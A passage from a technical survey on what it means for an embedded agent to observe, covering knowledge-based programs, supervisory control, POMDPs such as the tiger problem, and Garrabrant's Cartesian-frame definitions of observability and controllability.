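| 5 | 4, 5 or 6 | 4 |

With the first policy, the robot may pass through the region without ever getting a reading of 3. A reading of 4 could then come from position 5, so the robot doesn't know that it is in the region, and it is right not to halt. With the second policy, the robot always halts by position 4, because every possible reading there is 3, 4 or 5. It never reaches position 5, so a reading of 4 or 5 shows that it is in the region, and it is right to halt.

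The sensor is equally accurate under both policies, but the second makes the readings more informative by making some positions unreachable. Only the second policy guarantees that the robot stops in the region, assuming that the environment keeps moving it until it halts. The extra knowledge also depends on the robot halting reliably. If the system included runs in which it sometimes failed to halt when it should, the robot could no longer tell where it was from a reading of 5.

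### Programs that test for knowledge

The robot's instruction is a knowledge-based program, meaning one whose tests refer to what an agent knows. Such programs can be very general. For example, a sender can follow "keep sending the bit until you know that the receiver knows it" on any kind of line. If the line loses messages, the sender has to wait for an acknowledgement, but if every message arrives in the round it is sent, the sender can stop after one message and the receiver need not reply.

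A machine can't run such a program directly. It must base each test on its local state, but what it knows in that state depends on all the possible runs, which depend on the program. The usual solution, as *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (2009) explains, is to look for a fixed point. One starts with a set of runs, uses it to work out what the agent knows in each local state, and then finds the runs the program would produce. If these are the same runs, the set represents the program. There may be one such set, several or none.

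Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a single bit, which starts at 0 and which only the agent can change. The agent's local state is the value of the bit, so it has no clock. If its policy ever sets the bit to 1, it must do so in the first round, because its local state stays the same until the bit changes. That leaves two possible runs, one in which the agent sets the bit in the first round and one in which it never does. The table shows what happens with two programs.

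| Runs in the system | What the agent knows at the start | "Set the bit if you know it will be 1" | "Set the bit if you know it will never be 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never set | It will never be 1 | Don't set it: consistent | Set it: inconsistent |
| Set at once | It will be 1 | Set it: consistent | Don't set it: inconsistent |
| Both | Neither | Don't set it: inconsistent | Don't set it: inconsistent |

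The last row fails for both programs because an agent that doesn't set the bit can't produce the run in which it does. The first program therefore has two implementations, one that sets the bit and one that doesn't, and each makes the agent's knowledge of its own future correct. The second program has no implementation, because an agent that knew the bit would never be 1 would set it to 1. This agent is like the person who always does the opposite of what anyone predicts to her face, except that its own knowledge takes the place of the prediction.

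The robot example shows that the problem can arise without any mention of the future. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) gives an even smaller example. A variable *x* starts at 0, and the agent can't see it. The agent may set *x* to 3 if it knows that *x* is not 1, and may set *x* to 1 if it knows that *x* is not 3. Suppose 1 is reachable and 3 is not. Then the agent can't rule out 1, so it never sets *x* to 3, which is consistent with the assumption. It is equally consistent to assume that 3 is reachable and 1 is not. Knapp and colleagues observe that the more states are reachable, the less an agent knows, and that what it knows in turn affects which states are reachable.

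Fagin and colleagues prove that a knowledge-based program has exactly one representation if its tests don't refer to the future and every agent can always tell the time from its local state, given a mild condition on which runs are allowed. One can then build the runs round by round, because what an agent knows at time 5 depends only on the points at time 5, which have already been constructed. If the robot's local state includes the time, the only policy in the table that still works is halting on 3, 4 or 5. At time 3, for example, the robot can't have gone past position 3, so a reading of 4 shows that it is at position 3.

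Researchers have also tried to interpret programs that this theorem doesn't cover. Knapp and colleagues describe a method by De Haan and others that starts by treating every state as reachable and then recalculates until some set of states repeats. This gives every program a meaning, but it doesn't separate sensible programs from contradictory or self-fulfilling ones. Knapp and colleagues instead compute which behaviour must occur and which cannot, and leave the program's meaning undecided where behaviour falls into neither group. This seems better for an embedded agent, because the bit program with two implementations does leave its behaviour open.

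### Supervisors that reason about one another

Discrete-event control theory fits into this framework if a supervisor's local state is its estimate of which state the system might be in. Ritsuka and Rudie build on a translation that Ricker and Rudie published in 2007. Each world consists of the system's true state and every supervisor's estimate. The supervisors vote on whether an event may happen, based on what they know.

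A supervisor votes "on" if it knows that the event is either permitted or impossible, and "off" if it knows that the event is not permitted. If it knows neither, but knows that another supervisor will know that allowing the event is safe if it is permitted, it votes "weak off", which the other supervisor can overrule. Otherwise it abstains, and if everyone abstains, the event may go ahead. Ritsuka and Rudie rewrite the condition for successful control so that each line corresponds to one of these votes, which lets an engineer see what knowledge is missing when the condition fails.

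Ritsuka and Rudie also correct an error in the earlier version, which required supervisors to make the right decisions even in states that the system could reach only through a forbidden event. A supervisor that blocks the event need not consider those states, so the revision removes them from the worlds that the supervisor regards as possible. Like the robot, the supervisor can rule out some states because of its own policy. Here, though, there cannot be several competing solutions, because the engineer has fixed the permitted histories in advance. If the system does somehow enter a forbidden state, no world counts as possible under the revised definition, so the supervisor "knows" every statement, including the false ones.

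Cui and colleagues use knowledge about knowledge to study secrecy. They add an intruder to their example of the station that messages a robot only when it is certain that the robot has a signal. The station detects bridges and red checkpoints, while the intruder detects bridges and blue ones. On one route, the robot passes a red checkpoint, a blue one, a bridge and another red one. The station then knows that the robot has a signal, so it can send a message. The intruder doesn't know that the station knows this, because it has detected only a blue checkpoint and a bridge, which it would also detect on another route where the station would still be unsure.

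The translation between the two fields may be incomplete. Cui and colleagues cite recent work that found a "modeling gap" between partially observed discrete-event systems and Kripke structures, the networks of worlds that epistemic logicians use, even for standard properties involving observation. One difference is that an observer in a discrete-event system detects events, which are changes from one state to another, while a Kripke structure attaches facts to the states themselves. One way to connect them is to include each supervisor's estimate in a world along with the system's state, as Ritsuka and Rudie do.

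### The moon rock and the two primes

Wolpert objects that this definition of knowledge applies to things that know nothing. A rock on the moon is warmer in sunlight than in shade, so if its local state is its temperature, the rock "knows" whether it is in sunlight. Wolpert thinks an agent with knowledge must be able to answer questions about what it knows, which a rock can't do. He builds this ability into his own model of an observer, the inference device.

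Epistemic logicians can accept the conclusion about the rock, because they mean something weaker by "knowledge". Fagin and colleagues say that somebody analysing the system ascribes the knowledge from outside. They don't assume that an agent computes what it knows or can answer questions about it. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) likewise describes this notion as external and based on information. Engineers also talk this way when they say that one computer doesn't know that another has failed. They often mean only that the first computer's state would be the same if the second were working. In that sense the rock's temperature carries information about sunlight, but the rock has no choices that the information could guide.

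Wolpert also objects that in epistemic logic an agent must know every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. Suppose someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells the agent the product. The product has the same prime factors in every possible world, so the agent counts as knowing them, even if it cannot calculate them. The logics of sight have the same problem, because they also define knowledge as truth in every world that looks the same to the agent.

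The external reading partly answers this objection. The product determines the factors, so the agent's state contains that information even if the agent cannot extract it. Fagin and colleagues concede that this notion of knowledge does not suit some applications. Logicians have proposed several repairs, including limiting the agent's computing power, allowing it to reason illogically, and adding "impossible" worlds in which the laws of logic fail. Wolpert judges that none has been broadly convincing.

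The difference between having information and being able to use it can matter in practice. Fagin and colleagues study a group of computers that must all settle on the same value in the same round, even though some may fail to send or receive messages. Under an optimal protocol, the computers decide as early as their shared knowledge allows. But Fagin and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no optimal protocol runs in polynomial time (roughly, computing time that stays manageable as the problem grows). If the only failures are crashes, some optimal protocols do run in polynomial time.

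Garrabrant's prime-checking machine is a smaller example of the same gap. Once the machine's local state contains the number, the machine counts as knowing whether the number is prime, even before it has done any work. It still has to heat up before its answer can depend on that knowledge.

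## How do partially observable decision processes treat observation?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of an agent that acts in a world whose state it can't see directly. Every signal in a POMDP has a probability, so the agent can be more or less sure of a fact, and it can give up some reward to become surer. Under Kalman's definition and the logicians' definition, by contrast, something is either observable or not.

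### Signals and beliefs

In the model of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), the agent takes an action *a* in a hidden state *s* at each step and earns a reward *R*(*s*, *a*). The world moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and the agent receives a signal *o* with probability *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*). The observation function *O* depends on the action as well as the new state, because looking left and looking right produce different signals in the same room. The agent knows all three functions and tries to maximise its expected total reward.

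In this field "observation" usually means the signal itself. The model has no definition of observing a fact. Signals instead change the agent's belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything the agent has seen and done. If the old belief is *b*, the new one is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief. Multiplying by *O* gives more weight to states that make the signal likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

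Kaelbling describes a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. The agent starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its belief over the four cells becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). The agent observed the same thing both times, but the observations and moves together make cell 4 the most likely.

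The belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means nothing else in the agent's history would improve its predictions or its expected reward. The agent can therefore keep only the belief. That doesn't always save much memory, since a belief is a list of real numbers and can take infinitely many values.

### The tiger problem

In Kaelbling's best-known example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

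Suppose the agent begins with a belief of 0.5 for each side and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the belief becomes 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

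| Lead for the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

Over a long period, the best policy is to listen until one side has a lead of two and then open the other door. An agent that follows this policy doesn't need to store probabilities, only the current lead, which takes one of three values while the agent is listening. Less reliable signals require more memory. If the accuracy of listening falls to 0.65, for example, the agent should wait for a lead of five, and its record needs nine values.

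By the logicians' definition, the agent never knows where the tiger is, because no series of sounds rules out either door, but it still opens one. Kaelbling similarly points out that an agent fairly certain of a lock's combination might reasonably try it before looking for better evidence. A logic with only "known" and "unknown" can't represent this reasoning. The two approaches do agree about certainty. If the agent remembers its history, it has a belief of 1 in an event exactly when the event holds in every state that the history leaves possible.

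The model treats sensing as an ordinary action. Listening has a reward of −1, and the agent should choose it when the information is worth more than that penalty. The information's value depends on what the agent can still do with it. With two moves left, an undecided agent can hear one sound and reach a belief of 0.85, which is too low to justify opening a door. It will listen on its last move whatever it hears, so the first sound has no value. With three moves left, it can listen twice and open a door if the two sounds agree. This gives an average total reward of 2.72, compared with −3 for listening three times.

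Lin and Wonham's observability also depends on the agent's task, but only on whether the task ever requires the supervisor to act differently after histories it can't tell apart. A POMDP also accounts for how bad a mistake would be, so two agents with the same sensors can have good reason to spend different amounts of time observing.

### When signals reveal the state

Finding an exactly optimal policy for a POMDP is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which the signals reveal enough about the state to make the task easier.

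*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) proposes a condition that is easy to check. A decoder sees only the current signal and guesses the state, and it may guess randomly. The process is ρ-decodable if some decoder guesses correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The sounds in the tiger problem are 0.85-decodable, because the decoder can name the side that the sound came from. The corridor is ⅓-decodable, because the decoder can always recognise the goal but has to pick at random among the other three cells.

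For any fixed ρ, Dobson and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy as close to optimal as one likes in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If the agent could tell that the decoder had just been right, it could forget everything earlier. It can't tell, but a long run of wrong guesses is unlikely. In the corridor, the chance of twelve wrong guesses in a row is below 1%. The planner can therefore work with the recent actions and signals, plus a probability distribution over how long ago the decoder was last right.

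This is much weaker than recovering the state in Kalman's sense. A decoder that ignores the signal and guesses at random achieves 1/*n* in a process with *n* states, so every process is decodable to some degree. The guarantee is useful when ρ stays well above 1/*n* in large problems, because the exponent in the planning time grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

Golowich and colleagues earlier proved a similar guarantee under a stricter condition, which they also called observability. It requires that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different predictions about signals, so the corridor doesn't meet it.

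Planning assumes that the agent knows the model. An agent that has to learn the model by trial and error needs more informative signals. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination lock that gives no sign of progress until the last step. If the combination has nine steps with ten options each, the agent may have to try a billion combinations. Yet the lock has only two hidden states at each step, "still correct" and "already wrong", so it is ½-decodable, and an agent that knew the model could read the combination from it.

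Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the process to be "weakly revealing". This means that if each column of a matrix lists the probability of each signal in one state, the columns are linearly independent by at least some margin α, so no two mixtures of entirely different states predict the same signals. This is a rank condition, like Kalman's. If there are more states than signals, the matrix can instead list the probabilities of the next *m* signals under each sequence of actions. Under this condition, the agent can learn a nearly optimal policy in a number of trials that is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/α, although that number grows exponentially with *m*. The guarantee doesn't cover the computation between trials, which can still take exponential time.

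Having the option to look can be enough to meet this condition. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) considers agents that can choose to measure the hidden part of the state. It proves that such a process is weakly revealing over two steps if the reward depends only on the part the agent can always see. Having the option is also enough under Hermann and Krener's definition, where the mass of a cart is observable even if nobody pushes the cart.

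The weakly revealing condition is about what *future* signals reveal about the present state. These signals help with learning but may arrive too late for the current decision. Another condition, *L*-step decodability, requires that the last *L* signals and actions determine the present state exactly. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), this is plausible for some video games, where the program DQN succeeded using only the four most recent observations. It was less realistic in three simulated locomotion tasks, where errors in predicting the state persisted, especially in the early steps.

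### What the model leaves outside the world

Kaelbling's agent consists of an estimator that updates the belief and a policy that turns beliefs into actions. Neither is part of the hidden state, so the model makes several assumptions that an embedded agent can't rely on.

One assumption is that the observation function is fixed. Suppose a loud noise reduces the tiger agent's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65, and the agent doesn't notice. After two matching sounds, it will be 97% sure of the tiger's position when it should be only 78% sure, and opening the door it thinks is safe will lose about 15 on average. A modeller can fix this by adding the condition of the agent's ears to the hidden state, so that the agent has beliefs about its own hearing. But this only works for faults the modeller has thought of, and each one multiplies the number of states.

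The model also assumes that the agent stores its belief without loss, so it doesn't cover an agent that forgets, such as a driver who can't remember whether she has already passed an exit. It also assumes that updating the belief carries no penalty. Listening lowers the agent's reward by 1, but working out what the sound implies doesn't lower it further, however many states there are.

Finally, the policy affects the world only through the actions it produces. Neither the tiger's position nor the reward can depend on what the agent would have done after a different sound. This excludes Demski and Garrabrant's interviewer, who responds to what an applicant would do if he could get away with it.

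Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, object to the separation. They argue that the model assumes a perfect state exists "out there" and leaves the agent only to estimate it, whereas real agents also arrange their surroundings so that they have less to estimate. They mention a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook, and expert Tetris players who rotate pieces on the screen when they could do it in their heads. A POMDP can include a notebook as part of the hidden state, with actions for writing and reading. But the standard model gives the agent a perfect memory that takes no effort to use, so it can't explain why anybody would keep a notebook.

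Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that maximising reward isn't enough, and that agents also need a drive towards "coherence", a good fit between agent and environment. The examples don't establish this, because limited memory is enough to make the notebook useful. Their stronger argument is that an agent that learns only from reward may take a very long time to discover the habit of writing notes, because writing a note brings no immediate reward.

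### Models that put the agent inside

Other recent models keep most of the POMDP framework but place parts of the agent inside the world. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) treat the agent's sensors, policy and actuators as a subset of the environment's state. An observation is what the sensors register about that state. The agent is "sensitive" to some part of the state if that part can change how its sensors, policy or actuators work. For instance, an agent might need some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, so whether it finds that resource affects what it can see later. They argue, without proving a theorem, that agents that can suffer damage and die will try to keep their future options open, and that this can lead them to protect others on whom those options depend.

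*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) also lets the observation function vary. The probability of each signal depends on the sensor's current capacity, such as its bandwidth, which the agent may be able to change. The model includes a penalty for processing observations, which a standard POMDP doesn't have. Martin and colleagues give their agent a finite set of internal states and treat its sensor as part of the environment.

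In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) put the whole agent inside the world. Their world consists of cells that each hold a symbol, and the same local rule updates every cell. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is an automaton with input cells, internal cells and output cells, and its observation is the contents of its input cells. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another computes the next internal state.

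The future of a patch of cells depends on the patch and a ring of cells around it, and predicting more steps ahead requires a wider ring. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if an embedded automaton's input cells are exactly the ring around its internal cells, the automaton is equivalent to an agent with memory acting in a POMDP. The standard model therefore still applies to this embedded agent, but the world imposes limits. The automaton has finitely many internal states, so it can't produce some patterns of input and output. It also generally can't observe the world at the world's own level of detail or speed, because it occupies many cells and may need several world steps for each of its own.

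This makes "input" a very broad term. Anything that affects the internal cells has to come through the ring, so a collision that scrambles the agent's memory is an input too. The environments in Orseau and Ring's work that rewrite memories would count as sending signals. Every outside influence arrives as an observation under this definition, but the agent may not retain what it learned from earlier ones.

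Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such agents, called interactivity. It measures how much an agent's past behaviour helps predict its future behaviour, using the length of the shortest program that generates the behaviour. They prove that an agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can reach, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

A finite record can be enough if the agent's policy avoids situations that require more. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, illustrate this with a hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with the result of a new coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. After each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. A model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many states, because the agent could leave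 the bit alone indefinitely and keep becoming more certain of its value. A controller that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row gets at most three readings before replacing it. The number of readings for one value minus the number for the other can then only range from −3 to 3, which gives seven beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues show that a model of this controller and its environment together needs only finitely many states.

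The tiger agent's record stays small for the same reason, since the agent stops listening once the lead reaches two. But the small model predicts what happens if the agent keeps to its current policy, and it may not predict what would happen under the other policies the agent would have to consider to find a better one.

Meulemans and colleagues change the agent's hypotheses to "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. A percept consists of an observation and a reward. The agent updates its beliefs twice in each cycle, first on the action it takes and then on the percept it receives. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely. In the first, it and another agent each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the second, they each cooperate with probability 0.1. If it cooperates, its belief in the first universe rises from 0.5 to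 0.9, and the probability it gives to the other agent cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.82, before it receives a percept. A standard POMDP agent learns from its action only through the action's effect on the world.

The main results assume that the agent gives some initial weight to the true universe. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities. If several such agents interact, each eventually follows a policy close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'. The assumption is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, and adding hypotheses changes how the agent behaves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The agent must also give every available action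 some probability, because it can't work out what would follow from an action it is certain it won't take. The model covers an agent's uncertainty about itself but not damage to its memory, because it gives the agent a complete history that nothing can alter.

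## How do Cartesian frames define what an agent can observe?

In Cartesian frames, an agent observes an event if it can carry out every policy that depends on whether the event happens. This definition uses only the agent's options and the worlds they lead to, not signals, beliefs or memory, so a theorist can apply it without first deciding where the agent's inputs are.

### Options and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a rule that gives a world *a*·*e* for each *a* in *A* and *e* in *E*. If *A* and *E* are finite, the frame can be written as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and worlds as entries.

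A row can be a single act or a plan for a whole year. A column covers everything the agent doesn't choose, including how other people would respond to each of its options. The same worlds can be described with different agents. Rohin Shah's summary of the theory in the Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a sports team. If the team is the agent, the environment is the playing field and the other team. One can also treat a single player as the agent, in which case her team-mates are part of the environment too.

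Mathematicians had already studied such tables, which they call Chu spaces. Garrabrant and colleagues use that mathematics to work out how sets of options combine when agents act together, and how those sets change with the level of description. They take as basic an agent's ability to choose freely among its options. Their theory covers what an agent could do, not what it will or should do. Herrmann and Lopez-Wild rewrote the paper for philosophers.

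A Cartesian frame's table doesn't mark any facts as inputs or any moments as earlier than others. Similarly, game theorists can turn any game with sequential moves into a table of strategies, but that table doesn't directly show who moved first. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the theory's aim as recovering this kind of information from the pattern in which worlds recur in the frame's table.

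### Conditional policies

Let *S* be an event and let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be two of the agent's options. A conditional policy copies *a*₀ where *S* happens and *a*₁ where it doesn't. More exactly, it is an option *a* that satisfies two conditions in every column *e*:

- if *a*·*e* is in *S*, then *a*·*e* = *a*₀·*e*;
- if *a*·*e* is outside *S*, then *a*·*e* = *a*₁·*e*.

The event is observable if the agent has such an option for every pair *a*₀ and *a*₁. Both conditions apply to the world that the conditional policy itself produces, which matters when the agent's choice affects the event.

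Control has a simpler definition. An agent can ensure an event if some row lies wholly inside it, and can prevent the event if some row lies wholly outside it. The event is controllable if the agent can do both.

The umbrella agent has two rows when the curtain is drawn and four when it is open.

| Curtain | Observable events | Controllable events |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn | Only the empty event and the set of all worlds | Carrying; not carrying |
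| Open | These two, rain and sun | Carrying; not carrying; matching the weather; not matching it |

With the curtain drawn, the conditional policy of carrying the umbrella in rain and leaving it behind in sun would need a row containing both "umbrella, rain" and "no umbrella, sun", but neither row contains both. With the curtain open, every combination of an act in rain with an act in sun has its own row, so rain is observable. The extra rows also give the agent more control, since it can now make sure the umbrella matches the weather.

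If an agent observes two events, it also observes their union, their intersection and their complements. Swapping *a*₀ and *a*₁ proves this for complements. For the union of *S* and *T*, the agent has an option *a*₂ that copies *a*₀ in *S* and *a*₁ elsewhere, and therefore also an option that copies *a*₀ in *T* and *a*₂ elsewhere. In a finite set of worlds, everything an agent observes therefore comes from a single partition, much as everything it knows does in epistemic logic. As in that logic, an agent that observes some facts also observes whatever follows from them.

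The definition is demanding. Suppose the weather can be heavy rain, drizzle or sun, and the agent sees only whether there are drops on the window. Heavy rain always leaves drops, sun never does, and drizzle sometimes does. The possible worlds specify the weather and whether the agent carries an umbrella, but not whether there are drops. The agent can follow the sensible policy of carrying the umbrella exactly when it sees drops. But it can't observe whether there is heavy rain, because drizzle with drops looks the same. It can't observe whether it is sunny, because drizzle without drops looks the same. It can't observe whether it is drizzling, for both reasons. So the agent can't observe any fact about the weather, even though looking at the window helps it decide whether to carry the umbrella.

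*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions a more general notion that covers this case. An agent can distinguish two non-overlapping events if, for any options *a*₀ and *a*₁, it has an option that gives the same world as *a*₀ or *a*₁ in every column. This option must match *a*₀ wherever the first event happens and *a*₁ wherever the second happens. By this definition, the agent at the spotted window can distinguish heavy rain from sun. Garrabrant uses the simpler notion instead.

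### Why no event is both observable and controllable

If an event is observable, the worlds in each column of the table are either all inside it or all outside it. To prove this, suppose that *S* is observable but that in some column option *b* leads into *S* and option *c* leads outside it. The agent must then have an option *a* that copies *c* where *S* happens and *b* where it doesn't. This is impossible, because if *a* leads into *S* in this column, it must give the same world as *c*, which is outside *S*, and if *a* leads outside *S*, it must give the same world as *b*, which is inside *S*.

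The umbrella agent runs into this contradiction if it tries to carry an umbrella exactly when it carries none. A better sensor wouldn't help, because no option could satisfy both conditions.

Suppose *S* is controllable. Then one row lies wholly inside *S* and another lies wholly outside it, so every column contains a world in *S* and a world outside it. By the lemma, *S* can't be observable. The only exceptions are tables with at least one row and no columns. Their rows have no entries, so every row lies both wholly inside and wholly outside every event.

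An agent that can merely ensure an observable event has no real influence over it either. Every world in the row that ensures the event belongs to the event, so each column contains at least one such world. By the lemma, the rest of each column must then belong to the event too, so the event happens whatever the agent chooses.

The lemma gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for observability. For example, when the curtain is drawn, every world in the rain column still has rain, but the agent can't observe rain.

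This is consistent with Kalman's result that a cart with a motor and a position sensor is both controllable and observable. Events here are sets of complete histories, so "the cart is past the gate at noon" and "the cart is past the gate at one o'clock" are different events. At noon, the driver can observe the first and may be able to control the second. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes this as a hint that the table contains some notion of time, since the facts an agent observes must come "before" the facts it controls.

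### The bystander and the meteor

A bystander who has no influence on the weather or on anybody's umbrella has a table with one row and four columns, one for each world. She observes every event because she has only one option, so *a*₀, *a*₁ and the conditional policy are all that option. If the agent and the environment instead act as a single team, the table has four rows and one column. The team controls every event except the two trivial ones and observes only those two.

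The definition says that a helpless bystander can observe everything and an all-powerful team can observe nothing, which seems odd. Garrabrant replies that the theory starts from the choices an agent can make, so its closest equivalent to an input is whatever the agent can condition those choices on. An agent with one option trivially follows every conditional policy, because each policy selects that option. With too many options, an agent could make false the facts it was meant to condition on.

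A second odd case adds a column to the table of the umbrella agent with an open curtain. In it, a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row leads to the same world. The agent now controls nothing. Because the meteor may strike, it can't ensure that it carries an umbrella, and it can't prevent the event "umbrella or meteor". But it still observes whether the meteor strikes, even though it never exists in the world where that happens, because all its options lead to the same world in that column and so each one matches every other there.

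The loss of control is easy to repair. Garrabrant defines an operation called assuming, which keeps only some of the columns. Assuming that no meteor strikes restores the earlier table and the agent's control. One could also treat what the agent can ensure as its output, since it can still ensure "umbrella or meteor".

The observation of the meteor is harder to accept as observation in any ordinary sense. Garrabrant's reply explains why the definition gives this result, but it also means that an agent can observe a fact without receiving any information about it. Wolpert's moon rock is an extreme case. In epistemic logic, the rock knows only what its temperature determines, but in a Cartesian frame it observes everything in the universe because it has only one option. The definition is less trivial when the agent's options make a difference both where the event happens and where it doesn't.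 To observe the event, the agent must then be able to change what it does in one case without changing what it does in the other.

### Eight definitions in four pairs

Garrabrant later gave eight definitions of observing a finite partition, such as the partition of worlds by weather, and proved that they agree. The definitions form four pairs, which describe observation as conditional choice, a promise that an event holds, a lack of power where the event fails, and control that the agent receives and gives back. Two frames count as equivalent here if merging identical rows and identical columns makes them the same apart from labels.

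The first pair extends the definition already given. An agent observes a partition if it observes each part as an event. Equivalently, for every way of assigning an option to each part, the agent has a single option that follows the whole assignment. The umbrella agent at the open curtain has four options and there are two kinds of weather, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 assignments. For each assignment, the agent has an option that follows it.

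For the second pair, Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, divides the agent in two. One agent is promised rain and decides what to do in it, and the other does the same for sun. Each has a table with two rows and one column. An operation called the product combines these into a situation where the environment picks which of the two games to play. The agent has to be ready for either game, so each row of the product consists of one row from each table, while its columns are the columns of both. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows and two columns, which is the table for the open curtain. Starting from the agent behind the drawn curtain, the same construction also gives four rows, but that agent's actual table has only two, so it doesn't observe the weather.

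The third pair divides the agent into a team. Each member keeps all the worlds in view but has no power outside its own part of the partition. This means that if one of its options leads outside that part in some column, all its options lead to the same world in that column. The member responsible for rain has this table:

| Option | It rains | It is sunny and the other member carries | It is sunny and the other member doesn't |
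|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in rain | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |
| Don't carry in rain | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |

The rows differ only in the first column. The other member's decision is part of this member's environment, and the member responsible for sun has a mirror image of this table. Garrabrant combines the two members' tables with an operation called the tensor. A row for the team is again one row from each member. A column for the team gives each member an environment, which may depend on the other's choice, and the two members must always end up in the same world. Only two columns satisfy this, one for rain and one for sun, and the result is again the table with four rows.

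The last pair changes who chooses which part of a partition happens. Internalizing the partition gives the agent that choice. Externalizing it gives the choice to the environment but lets the agent's remaining choices depend on it. An agent observes a partition if internalizing and then externalizing it returns an equivalent table. When the umbrella agent internalizes the weather, it can choose any of the four worlds. When it then externalizes the weather, it has to choose what to do in rain and what to do in sun, which gives four rows. This is the table it began with if the curtain was open. With the curtain drawn, it began with only two rows, so it couldn't observe the weather.

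The proofs link all of these definitions to the product. By the lemma on columns, each column belongs to exactly one part of an observable partition, so the columns divide among the smaller games. A row of the product picks an option for each part, and the conditional policies guarantee that the original agent already has an option that does the same. In the team version, each member's extra columns only describe what the others do, so combining the members gives the product again. Internalizing the partition turns "the environment picks the game" into "the agent picks the game", and externalizing it reverses the change. Several steps handle the parts one at a time, so the proofs cover only finite partitions. Garrabrant expects many of the definitions to extend to infinite ones.

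Readers who checked the proofs found problems in extreme cases. If there are no possible worlds, the two definitions in the first pair can disagree, so Garrabrant now requires at least one world. If a table has no rows and no columns, the agent observes every partition under the promise definition but not always under the constructive team definition. The reader who noticed this confirmed that the equivalence holds if the team definitions make an exception for an agent without options. Another step in the proof treated columns with identical entries as the same column, and merging duplicate columns beforehand fixed the error.

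Garrabrant also made a related claim about control, that an agent free to pick which of two games to play controls only what it could control in one of them. Ramana Kumar found a counterexample in which the agent can ensure an event but not prevent it in the first game, and can prevent it but not ensure it in the second. An agent that can pick the game can either ensure or prevent the event, so it controls the event, and Garrabrant deleted the claim. Kumar has since formalised results about Cartesian frames in HOL, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, as he mentions in the discussion printed with *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a later talk by Garrabrant.

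### When observation is only approximate

The promise version and the team version are equivalent for exact observation, but they can be relaxed in different ways. In the promise version, an agent that observes rain then acts as if the sunny worlds didn't exist, which decision theorists call updating. The team version matches the updateless view: the agent becomes the part of itself that affects only rainy worlds, but it still takes the sunny worlds into account.

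Suppose the agent can carry an umbrella in rain only if it bought one the day before, and the worlds record how much money it has. On a sunny day, the agent then has slightly less money if it chose "carry only in rain" than if it chose "never carry". No option gives it both an umbrella in rain and the price of the umbrella still unspent in sun, so strictly speaking the agent can't observe rain.

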